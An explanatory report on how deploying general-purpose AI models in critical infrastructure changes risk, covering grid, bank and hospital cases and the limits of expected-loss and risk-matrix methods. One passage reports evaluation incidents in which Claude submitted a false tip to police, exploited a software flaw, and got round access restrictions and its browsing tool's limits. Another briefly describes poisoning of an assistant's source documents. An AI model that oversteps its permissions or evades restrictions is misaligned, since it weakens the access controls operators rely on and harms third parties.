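# Risk from General-Purpose AI Models in Critical Infrastructure

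## What is the argument that a model's risk depends on where it is used?

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model can write advertisements, summarise medical notes and advise power station staff. Safety engineers have long held that a component's danger depends on the system around it. Some AI researchers now apply that view to general-purpose models. They argue that risk rises when companies put these models into power grids, banks, hospitals and industrial plants, even if the models themselves don't change.

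Take a model that gives a wrong answer once in every 1,000. A retailer uses it to draft marketing copy. A grid company uses it in a control room to draft switching instructions, the orders that tell staff which lines and breakers to open or close. Suppose that both firms act on every answer as it comes, that a bad piece of copy costs the retailer $200 to withdraw, and that a bad switching instruction costs $2 million on average in damaged equipment and lost supply. (The costs are illustrative.) Risk, on the usual definition, is the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its consequence. Per answer, then:

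- Marketing copy: 1/1,000 × $200 = $0.20
- Switching instructions: 1/1,000 × $2,000,000 = $2,000

The likelihood is the same in both lines, so the control room carries 10,000 times the risk entirely because of the consequence. Adding up likelihood times consequence for all the events that might happen gives the expected loss, which is a useful measure but an unreliable one where disasters are rare and very large.

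Researchers are already building something like the control-room model in this example. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a language model trained to propose which transmission lines to open during the planned shutoffs that utilities use to avoid starting wildfires. The model only makes proposals, in a form that existing grid-analysis software can check. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the two firms would have equal error rates. General models lack knowledge of power-system physics and grid safety requirements, so the control room's error rate would, if anything, be higher.

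Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, without giving numbers, that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in a high-stakes setting but will probably do more harm there. They are writing about people losing control of advanced AI, but the reasoning also applies to critical infrastructure.

### Infrastructure, roles and levels

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in this field, lists energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance as representative sectors. Official lists differ on some sectors. Stix and colleagues note that an EU cybersecurity directive includes space and public administration, while the US list includes dams and the defence industrial base.

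Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes and equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. OT also includes a building's fire controls and door-access system.

Three companies usually stand between a model and its effects. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds a product around it, such as a switching assistant, and the operator is the utility, bank, hospital or plant that uses the product. One company may fill two of these roles. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU AI Act calls the developer the "provider" of the model and the integrator a "downstream provider", and the operator is usually a "deployer". The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to include providers, importers and distributors as well.

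At an industrial site, the harm that an AI model's wrong output can do depends partly on how close the output gets to the machinery. The Purdue model, a standard way of ranking that distance, sorts devices and networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table is based on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australian and other allied agencies.

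| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers of a process or line | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of a process or line, including operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance predictions; recommendations to operators |
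| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT data alongside business data |

CISA finds predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. The retailer's copywriting is ordinary work on the business network. A switching assistant in a control room would sit at level 2 or 3, with only a person or checking software between its advice and the breakers. The level is only a rough guide to how serious a failure would be. A language model on the business network can still wreck a turbine if it writes a bad maintenance schedule and the engineers follow it. The levels are also little help in ranking risks at a bank, whose worst failures could all happen at levels 4 and 5.

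### Why a capability threshold cannot register a deployment

Developers of the most advanced models have mostly organised their safety commitments around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the threshold more narrowly, as the level at which access to the model would significantly improve someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

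In rough outline, the developer picks a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for how much of it would be too much. It then tests the model, trying to draw out everything the model can do. If the results reach the threshold, the developer has to add protections or hold the model back until they are in place.

This procedure uses only facts about the model. Let T(m) be the test result of model m, and R(m, d) the risk of using m in deployment d. When a utility adopts a model that a retailer already uses, d changes but m does not. R may rise ten-thousandfold, as it did above, but T(m) stays the same because it does not depend on d.

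This is less of an oversight than it sounds, because developers wrote their thresholds largely with deliberate misuse in mind. Capability is a fair proxy for that risk, since a person who wants to build a weapon will use the model wherever it can do harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk in this sense. For ordinary mistakes, capability is a poor proxy and can even mislead about whether risk is rising or falling. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so companies trust it with more. Suppose the model in the example improves tenfold, to one wrong answer in 10,000, and a firm therefore moves it from copywriting to switching. The expected loss per answer rises from 20 cents to $200. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to push AI systems into higher-stakes work as their abilities grow.

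Companies could have based their thresholds on deployment instead of capability from the start. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which lets a company define its thresholds by "deployment contexts" as well as by capabilities, estimates of risk or safeguards.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which assesses a model's abilities, from "downstream" safety, which assesses a product in its place of use. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so designers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. One automotive standard lets engineers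 assess a part out of context, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because a car might have one at each wheel or a single one on the rear axle, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. Assessing a general-purpose model out of context is far harder, since nobody can list all its uses.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, one cannot meaningfully ask a safety question about a model without specifying a context. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to other failures. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected to the blanket statement, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment. For ordinary errors, the risk formula is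 compatible with both views. Work on the model has the large advantage of lowering the rate of wrong answers in every deployment at once. But only someone who knows the deployment can tell how much harm a wrong answer will do there, or arrange for somebody to catch it.

### Error and attack

A model can contribute to infrastructure harm in three ways. It can make a mistake. Someone can attack it, for instance by planting false text in the documents it reads. Or someone can use it to attack infrastructure that may contain no AI. The US Department of Homeland Security's framework for AI in critical infrastructure, as summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), divides the risks in much the same way, into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation.

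An error and an attack can look the same to control room staff. Thapa and colleagues imagine a transmission company that has bought an AI assistant to read manuals, incident tickets and notes on the layout of the grid. An adversary tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A member of staff who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. An out-of-date manual could lead to the same result without an adversary.

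Engineers can estimate the rate of ordinary errors by testing a model on enough representative cases. But someone attacking the model chooses the input and the moment, so an error rate of one in 1,000 in testing is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed. Attacks that use AI depend on what the attacker's model can do and hardly at all on whether the victim has one. Capability thresholds therefore suit them well, and METR lists cyberattack among the abilities that the policies most often cover. Such thresholds account for attacks on the grid but not for the risks that arise when grid operators use a model themselves.

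Ordinary error is the main subject here. It corresponds to what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunction", as opposed to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### The premises

To conclude that putting general-purpose models into critical infrastructure raises risk, and that the increase goes unexamined, one needs four premises:

1. Models go on making errors.
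2. Integration into infrastructure raises the consequences of an error.
3. Safeguards do not fully offset that increase.
4. Nobody has the job of checking.

The claim that models will keep making errors is the easiest to accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the performance of leading systems as "jagged", with gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but failures at counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Models have improved a good deal since the report came out in February 2026, but the argument requires only that their error rate fall more slowly than the consequences of an error rise. Better models alone would let the control room match the retailer's 20 cents an answer only if they erred no more than once in ten million answers.

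Whether integrating a model raises the consequences of a failure depends on the model's task as well as where it is used. Stix and colleagues call a use high-stakes when a malfunction could be expected to do severe damage, and when the setting is complex and leaves little time to react, so that one failure sets off others. They count a military system in active use for targeting as high-stakes, but not one that transliterates archive documents. By the same reasoning, a utility that has a model write its newsletter does not increase the risk to the grid. Claims about "AI in critical infrastructure" are therefore of little use if they don't distinguish a model that writes a newsletter from one used in grid switching.

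Most of the disagreement is likely to be about safeguards. Suppose that engineers and checking software catch 99 of every 100 bad switching instructions. The expected loss then drops from $2,000 an answer to $20, which is still a hundred times the retailer's 20 cents. To match the retailer, the checks could miss only one bad instruction in 10,000. But it is fairer to compare the control room with itself before it adopted the model than with a retailer. If its engineers used to make an equally costly mistake in one of every 500 instructions, a model that makes one in every 1,000 instructions has halved the risk, provided the checks catch its mistakes as well as they caught the engineers'. Showing that the model raises risk therefore requires a comparison with the old way of working, not just the model's error rate.

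*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, includes one comment that catastrophe remains possible if national infrastructure depends on fragile AI components with no fallback, and that stress testing, fail-safe design and human oversight reduce the risk considerably. The comment includes no numbers, so it doesn't settle the disputed question of how much these measures reduce the risk.

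The claim that nobody checks is about institutions. The developer who knows the model has usually never seen the plant, and the plant's operator can seldom look inside the model. Another expert in the same study said that developers should tell deployers clearly how capable and robust their models are, but do not. In its weak form, the claim is that capability thresholds don't make anyone responsible for assessing a particular deployment, which follows from what they measure. The strong form, that no law, regulator or contract makes anyone responsible, is a much larger claim. There is already some evidence against it, since CISA asks infrastructure owners to settle roles and responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator, though its guidance is voluntary.

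## Where are general-purpose models used in infrastructure, and what errors have been seen?

In the electricity deployments that companies and laboratories have described in most detail, a language model advises staff and people still operate the equipment. But much of what the industry calls AI is older and narrower. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reported that the two US utilities saved $20 million from dispatch optimisation (choosing which power plants run, and when) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Those are typical jobs for narrow machine learning, meaning a predictive model trained for one task. CISA notes that engineers have used machine learning and statistical models in infrastructure for many years.

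Engineers can plan a margin around a demand forecast's usual error because the forecast is a number, which can only be too high or too low. A margin is harder to set for a language model, which can give a wrong answer in fluent prose to any question staff ask. Reported savings from forecasting are therefore poor evidence for or against putting a language model in a control room.

### Electricity

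The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for most of California. It serves 32 million consumers, according to the trade publication GovTech, and oversees grid reliability in much of the western United States. Its trial of a generative AI system was the first by a US grid operator, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). The system helps staff review outage requests, most of which come from the owners of power plants and lines who want to take equipment out of service, often for maintenance. Reviewers have to check that the grid can cope without that equipment.

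The fullest account of the system is *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that sells it. The system was in production by the summer of 2026. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generators and another 200 for transmission lines, and reviewing them takes analysts roughly 40 hours, or about three and a half minutes each. OATI built several agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. One writes a nightly report that flags anomalies in the next day's outages, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Some agents are triggered by events, but none of them switches any equipment. They give advice and write drafts, and the reviewers make the final decisions.

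Suppose the owners of two lines into the same city ask to take them out of service on the same day. The agent misses the conflict, so the nightly report doesn't flag it, and a reviewer with hundreds of other requests approves both. The next day a third line fails, the last one overloads, and control room staff have to cut off customers to save it. Simulating the grid with both lines out would show the danger in advance. Khuhro says agents can run such simulations to test their own recommendations.

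Reviewers have the final say, but whether that makes this safe depends on how carefully they check requests the agent hasn't flagged. Suppose reviewers working alone missed a share *h* of dangerous requests, and that the agent now fails to flag a share *a* of them, of which reviewers miss a share *r*. If reviewers always act on a flag, the share of dangerous requests that get through changes from *h* to *a* × *r*. With *h* at 10%, *a* at 5% and *r* at 50%, it falls from 10% to 2.5%. With *a* at 20% and *r* at 80%, it rises to 16%. CISA warns that people who rely too heavily on AI can miss whatever the AI misses, which would mean *r* rises towards 100%. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York's audit of its utilities' use of AI also cited "growing dependency" as a risk.

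Khuhro gives no figure for any of the three shares. The main published result is that the system analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that time was also the first measure CAISO chose for the pilot, and that CAISO first had to work out how long its staff took without the system. A similar baseline for missed conflicts would be much more useful for judging risk. Saving time also makes it harder to keep *r* low, since the largest savings come from reviewers spending less time on requests that the agent has passed.

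Other projects bring language models closer to live operations. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes eGridGPT, which researchers at the US national laboratory designed to help control room staff make decisions and interpret data. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented an eGridGPT dashboard for alarms from SCADA, the software staff use to monitor and control remote equipment. The dashboard's model runs on site rather than in the cloud. The utility Southern California Edison has designed a tool that answers plain-language questions about faults in its telecoms equipment. DISTRIBUTECH's *How Generative AI Can Enhance Utility Network Operations Centers* (2026) calls the tool a "vision", so it may not be in use yet.

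### Finance and health care

Narrow models have made decisions in finance for years. A fraud detector, for example, blocks card payments many times a day before any person looks at them. Banks and hospitals have adopted general-purpose models largely for writing, summarising and searching, where an employee sees the output before it has any effect. The two examples that follow are hypothetical.

A bank's payments team uses a language model to turn customers' emailed instructions into draft payments. One email thread contains two account numbers because a supplier changed banks. The model picks the old one, which now belongs to somebody else. The employee who approves the draft checks the name and the amount, and releases the money because both are correct. Many account numbers contain check digits that let software catch typing errors, but the old number is valid, so it passes. Only verifying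 that the account belongs to the named supplier would stop the payment.

In a hospital, a model drafts a discharge summary from a patient's notes. The doctors halved the dose of a blood pressure drug on the third day, but the summary gives the first day's dose. A tired doctor signs it, and the patient's family doctor copies the dose into a prescription. The pharmacist's software raises no alarm because the dose is within the normal range, so the patient takes twice the intended amount.

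In both cases the error gets through because it looks like a correct answer. Older safeguards in these sectors catch malformed entries and extreme values well, which are typical of typing mistakes. A language model is more likely to produce a plausible value that belongs somewhere else. A single error does less harm than one on a grid, since it affects one account or one patient and the bank may recover the money. Large losses would require the same error to recur across many cases before anyone noticed.

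### Industrial control and the Purdue levels

CISA's December 2025 table of AI uses by Purdue level mixes established uses with potential ones, so an entry does not prove that any plant uses AI that way. The electricity projects only loosely match CISA's finding that language models are used mostly on business networks, at levels 4 and 5. The levels below are estimates based on the data each tool handles.

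| Tool | Status | What the model does | Probable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage agents | In production | Draft reviews, answer questions, raise alerts | 3 or 4 |
| eGridGPT | Research project | Advises control room staff | 2 or 3 |
| eGridGPT's alarm dashboard | Laboratory tool | Helps staff to interpret SCADA alarms | 2 or 3 |
| Southern California Edison's fault assistant | Planned | Answers questions about telecoms faults | 3 or 4 |

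Accounts differ on how far AI has moved towards direct control. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, reports that utilities are adopting AI quickly for forecasting and planning but only to a limited extent for autonomous real-time control. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, describes factories, grids and data centres moving AI into the control loop, where software adjusts equipment directly, and says that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. The article names no sites and doesn't separate language models from the predictive controllers that CISA places at level 1. Most of the AI in control loops is probably predictive and the agents are probably still experiments, which would make the two accounts compatible.

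POWER Magazine explains that large public models have to run in the cloud, and that engineers are alarmed by the thought of connecting one to a plant's control system. This barrier is weakening because operators can instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Khuhro reports that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, is exploring this for grid data and alarms. A model that fits on a utility's own hardware will often be less capable than the best cloud models, so protecting data this way may also lead to more errors. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, though these need not be language models.

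Code written by a model can cause errors at a level where the model itself does not run. A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer at level 1 that opens valves and starts pumps according to a program. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot on an office computer, at level 4, to write part of that program, and the model leaves out the rule that stops a pump when its tank is empty. The engineer tests the code with a full tank, sees it work, and loads it onto the controller. The faulty code then runs continuously at level 1 and will damage the pump the first time the tank runs dry. A list of where a company's models run would not include this risk.

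The list is even shorter if the company doesn't know that the engineer used a chatbot. Thapa and colleagues call this "shadow AI", the use of AI systems without approval, documentation or a formal risk assessment. They say that in infrastructure it may include asking public tools for help with troubleshooting, code, incident analysis and operational decisions. Surveys are likely to undercount it because managers can't report use they haven't seen and employees have reason not to mention it.

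### Recorded errors and incidents

Grid specialists report mostly mundane errors. At the same 2026 meeting where CAISO presented its agents, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described how language models invent data classes that are not in the standard vocabulary for power systems. They also ignore instructions, for instance by writing a database query in the wrong language. Khuhro, who has a specialised product to sell, adds that a general chatbot might take "COI" to mean a certificate of insurance, when a grid operator means the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link.

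Many of these mistakes are harmless because they are easy to notice. For example, a query in the wrong language returns an error message, and the engineer tries again. A valid query for the wrong data, such as yesterday's line ratings instead of today's, is worse because the answer looks normal. Anderson's laboratory warned that stale or poorly managed data leads to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures, in which one fault overloads the next piece of equipment.

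AI agents can cause trouble by acting directly, without anyone following their advice. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running a test in which it invented tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police records show that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The department was unaware of it until Anthropic made contact on October 7, 81 days later.

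The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted them into four groups: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

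These were not infrastructure failures, but infrastructure operators could be exposed to similar mistakes. The police department had not deployed Claude. The model's mistake reached it through a public web form, so even a careful assessment of the department's own AI systems would not have covered the risk. Similarly, a false outage report sent through a utility's web form might bring out a repair crew.

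The other detail is what Anthropic calls "persistence". In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Unlike a wrong answer, this behavior can weaken the protection that a restriction gives. Plants often rely on access limits to keep office software away from machinery. An agent that cannot get pressure readings from the approved database might fetch them through a maintenance login that somebody left open. Even if the readings are correct, the agent may have opened a path that the engineers meant to keep shut.

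The published accounts of the electricity projects describe no blackout, injury or damaged equipment that anyone has traced to a general-purpose model. This is weak evidence that models have caused none, because the most detailed account comes from a vendor and such a failure would be difficult to trace. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Lee similarly complains that too many companies with industrial sites collect too little data from their control networks to establish the cause of an incident, with or without AI. If an engineer follows bad advice from a model and nobody has recorded the advice, investigators will probably blame the engineer.

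## Is likelihood times consequence a sound measure of this risk?

Multiplying likelihood by consequence is a sound way to compare safeguards against ordinary errors, which happen often enough for an operator to count. It summarizes the risk of rare disasters poorly, and it can badly mislead when the risk depends on what an attacker chooses to do.

### The formula for a deployed model

An error can end in several ways, so the full formula is a sum over scenarios. If scenario *i* has likelihood *pᵢ* and consequence *cᵢ*, then:

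Expected loss = *p₁c₁* + *p₂c₂* + … + *pₙcₙ*

For a model in daily use, it helps to break the likelihood into parts that somebody could measure:

Expected loss per year = uses per year × errors per use × chance that an error gets past the checks × average harm

Take the control room described earlier, with one wrong switching instruction in 1,000, checks that catch 99 of every 100 errors, and an average harm of $2 million. Suppose the model drafts 20,000 instructions a year:

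- 20,000 × 1/1,000 = 20 wrong instructions
- 20 × 1/100 = 0.2 that get past the checks, or one every five years
- 0.2 × $2,000,000 = $400,000 a year

The $2 million is itself an average over scenarios. It could come from this mix, which is as invented as the other figures:

| What the uncaught error causes | Times per year | Cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local damage | 0.18 | $100,000 | $18,000 |
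| City-wide outage | 0.0198 | $10 million | $198,000 |
| Regional blackout | 0.0002 | $920 million | $184,000 |
| Total | 0.2 | | $400,000 |

Nearly half of the expected loss comes from a blackout that happens once in 5,000 years.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, proposed a similar expansion, in which the chance that a failure leads to harm depends on how automated the system is. In their invented example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures cause harm, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, it loses $225,000, so paying them $100,000 a month costs far less than the losses they prevent. A utility can use the same calculation to compare the price of a better model with the price of better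 checks, since halving either the failure rate or the share of failures that cause harm halves the loss. Srivastava and Sah suggest that the failure rate is mainly the developer's responsibility and the share that cause harm is mainly the deployer's.

Their version assumes that harm only follows a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) later dropped that assumption, because a system can also do harm through misuse or while working as intended. An assistant might draft a correct order to cut power to a district when nobody in the control room knows that a clinic's backup generator there is out of service. No error rate would include that case, so an operator has to estimate it separately.

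### Why Kaplan and Garrick kept the whole list

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made the standard objection to the formula in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They called "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred to say "probability and consequence". They defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario gives a triplet of description, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the complete set of triplets.

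A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million and a 1 in 1 million chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $10,000. A large utility could pay the $1 million out of its yearly budget, but a $10 billion loss would bankrupt most utilities and leave customers or the state to pay. The first estimate is also easier to check, because a few years of records from a hundred similar plants would show whether 1 in 100 was about right. No record could do that for the 1 in 1 million estimate, and if the real chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100,000.

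A government that faces thousands of unrelated risks can reasonably treat two risks with the same expected loss as equal, because its losses will average out. This reasoning fails if the risks share a cause. When many utilities rely on the same model, their total expected loss is still the sum of their individual expected losses, but the losses may all occur in the same year.

Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single number with a risk curve, which gives the likelihood of losing at least a given amount. For the control room, uncaught errors costing at least $100,000 happen 0.2 times a year, those costing at least $10 million 0.02 times, and those costing $920 million 0.0002 times. With these figures, a board can ask whether the company would survive a $920 million loss, a possibility that the single figure of $400,000 a year does not show.

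They thought the curve was still incomplete, because nobody knows the frequencies exactly. They distinguished frequency, which can in principle be counted, from probability, which expresses how confident someone is. The full description of a risk is then a family of curves. For example, an engineer might be 50% confident that blackouts happen no more than once in 5,000 years, but 90% confident only that they happen no more than once in 500.

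Critics of an early nuclear safety study had complained that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category for everything the analysts had not thought of. The evidence for how likely such an event is comes from the years of operation so far, in which none has happened. This is good evidence for a type of turbine with decades of service, but much weaker evidence for CAISO's outage agents, which have been in production for only months.

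### Cox on matrices and on attackers

Many organisations never get as far as numbers. They sort likelihood and consequence into bands and read a rating off a grid, called a risk matrix. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such a grid can put risks in the wrong order. Here is a small one:

| | Costs less than $10 million | Costs more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% likely in a year | Medium | High |
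| Less than 10% likely in a year | Low | Medium |

A 9% chance of losing $9 million is rated "low", while a 12% chance of losing $100,000 is rated "medium". The expected losses are $810,000 and $12,000, so the "low" risk is more than 67 times as large.

Moving the boundaries does not fix this. A line joining risks of equal size slopes across the grid, while the edges of the boxes are vertical or horizontal, so some boxes will always contain risks from both sides of the line. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) works through Cox's proof that only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets three modest consistency rules. In that colouring, every box in the lowest likelihood band is green, the colour for low risk. A regional blackout rare enough to fall in that band would therefore get the same rating as a minor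 fault.

Cox's most serious finding was that a matrix can do worse than guessing when severe events are rarer than mild ones, as they usually are in infrastructure. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on twelve infections transmitted by blood transfusion. Their matrix ranked the real infections correctly, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They got a wrong ranking only after adding four invented cases that fitted the pattern in the data. They advised continuing to use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. That seems reasonable for a first sorting of risks but too lenient for deciding whether to put a model in a control room. Engineers are already applying such likelihood bands, from "frequent" to "improbable", to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and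 Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) does this, although it describes determining an AI system's probability of failure as an open problem.

For deliberate attacks, analysts often use a three-part version of the formula, which multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised several such methods used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure. One problem is that the factors are correlated. Suppose a substation has a guard on half of all nights, and an attack succeeds only when the guard is away. The average vulnerability is 50%. But an attacker who watches the site will choose an unguarded night and succeed every time, so multiplying the averages gives half the real risk.

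Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, added that attackers may learn things the defender doesn't know. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one, cutting the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. If the attacker chooses the attack with the better odds, the defender should protect only against B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, protecting against both saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only against B still saves 540,000. Protecting against both is then the better choice, even though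 the defender's original estimates are the same.

Estimating the likelihood of an attack can make the estimate wrong. If a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood and the attacker responds by avoiding the top two, the ranking no longer holds. The method is better suited to storms and worn bearings, which don't adapt to the assessment.

### Where general-purpose models strain the formula

The likelihoods are the weakest inputs. Probabilistic risk assessment, a method nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, splits a plant into parts with known failure rates and combines those rates using diagrams of how one failure leads to another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a power network divides neatly into generators, lines and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts. It compares the task to modelling a control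 system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. That overstates the difficulty for a utility that runs one fixed version of a model on its own computers, since engineers can test that version on a sample of real requests. It better describes a cloud service whose developer replaces the model every few months, because each replacement makes the old error rate a less reliable guide to the new one.

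Without a history of failures, an analyst can't work out the likelihood of one from the size of a single loss. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah set that loss equal to their formula, with $500 million as the most the firm could have lost, and concluded that the release had about a 98% chance of failing. But the formula gives an average over many releases, and $440 million was the result of one. A release with a 1% chance of failure could have produced the same loss.

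Expected loss is also hard to estimate from past records when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for much of the total. Ten years of records from the control room would contain about two uncaught errors, and most likely both would have caused only local damage. An analyst working from those records would estimate an expected loss of 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000 a year, a twentieth of the true figure, and would find no sign in them that the estimate was too low.

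Attackers make the error rate unstable, since one reliable trick can raise it from 0.1% to nearly 100%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its reach, meaning the accounts, systems or money within the agent's scope. It warns that data on past rates of harmful action are scarce, that these rates shift over time, and that adversaries work to make them obsolete. A capable attacker also deletes logs and tries to act faster than the repair team, so containment gets worse as the damage grows.

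The same paper treats an agent's risk as building up with each step it takes without review. If each step has a chance *h* of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ. If *h* is one in 1,000, that chance is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200, so an agent that works twice as long between reviews is nearly twice as likely to take a harmful action. The paper describes this growth as faster than linear, but under its formula the growth is slightly slower than linear.

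The most common mistake with the formula is probably to change one factor and assume that the others stay put. Suppose a new version of the control-room model makes a tenth as many errors, one in 10,000. With everything else the same, the expected loss would fall from $400,000 a year to $40,000. But engineers who almost never see a mistake tend to look less closely, and management may drop the second signature. If the checks now miss one error in five instead of one in 100, the sum becomes:

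20,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5 × $2,000,000 = $800,000

The better model has doubled the expected loss, even before the utility gives it more important work. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation, though they admit that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight Capital. They leave open whether more automated systems also end up in higher-stakes settings. The multiplication is still valid in all these cases if the operator measures each factor again after the upgrade, under the new working conditions.

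### Risk estimates for advanced AI

Developers could in principle set their limits in terms of risk, which would take account of where a model is used. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. One of its examples from older industries is the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable.

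Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle than capability thresholds but too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. They also warned that a company facing a numerical risk limit might produce conveniently low estimates. Their advice made sense for their subject, a developer deciding whether to release a model. It works less well for a utility deciding whether to adopt one, because replacing a risk limit with a capability limit again leaves the deployment out of the test.

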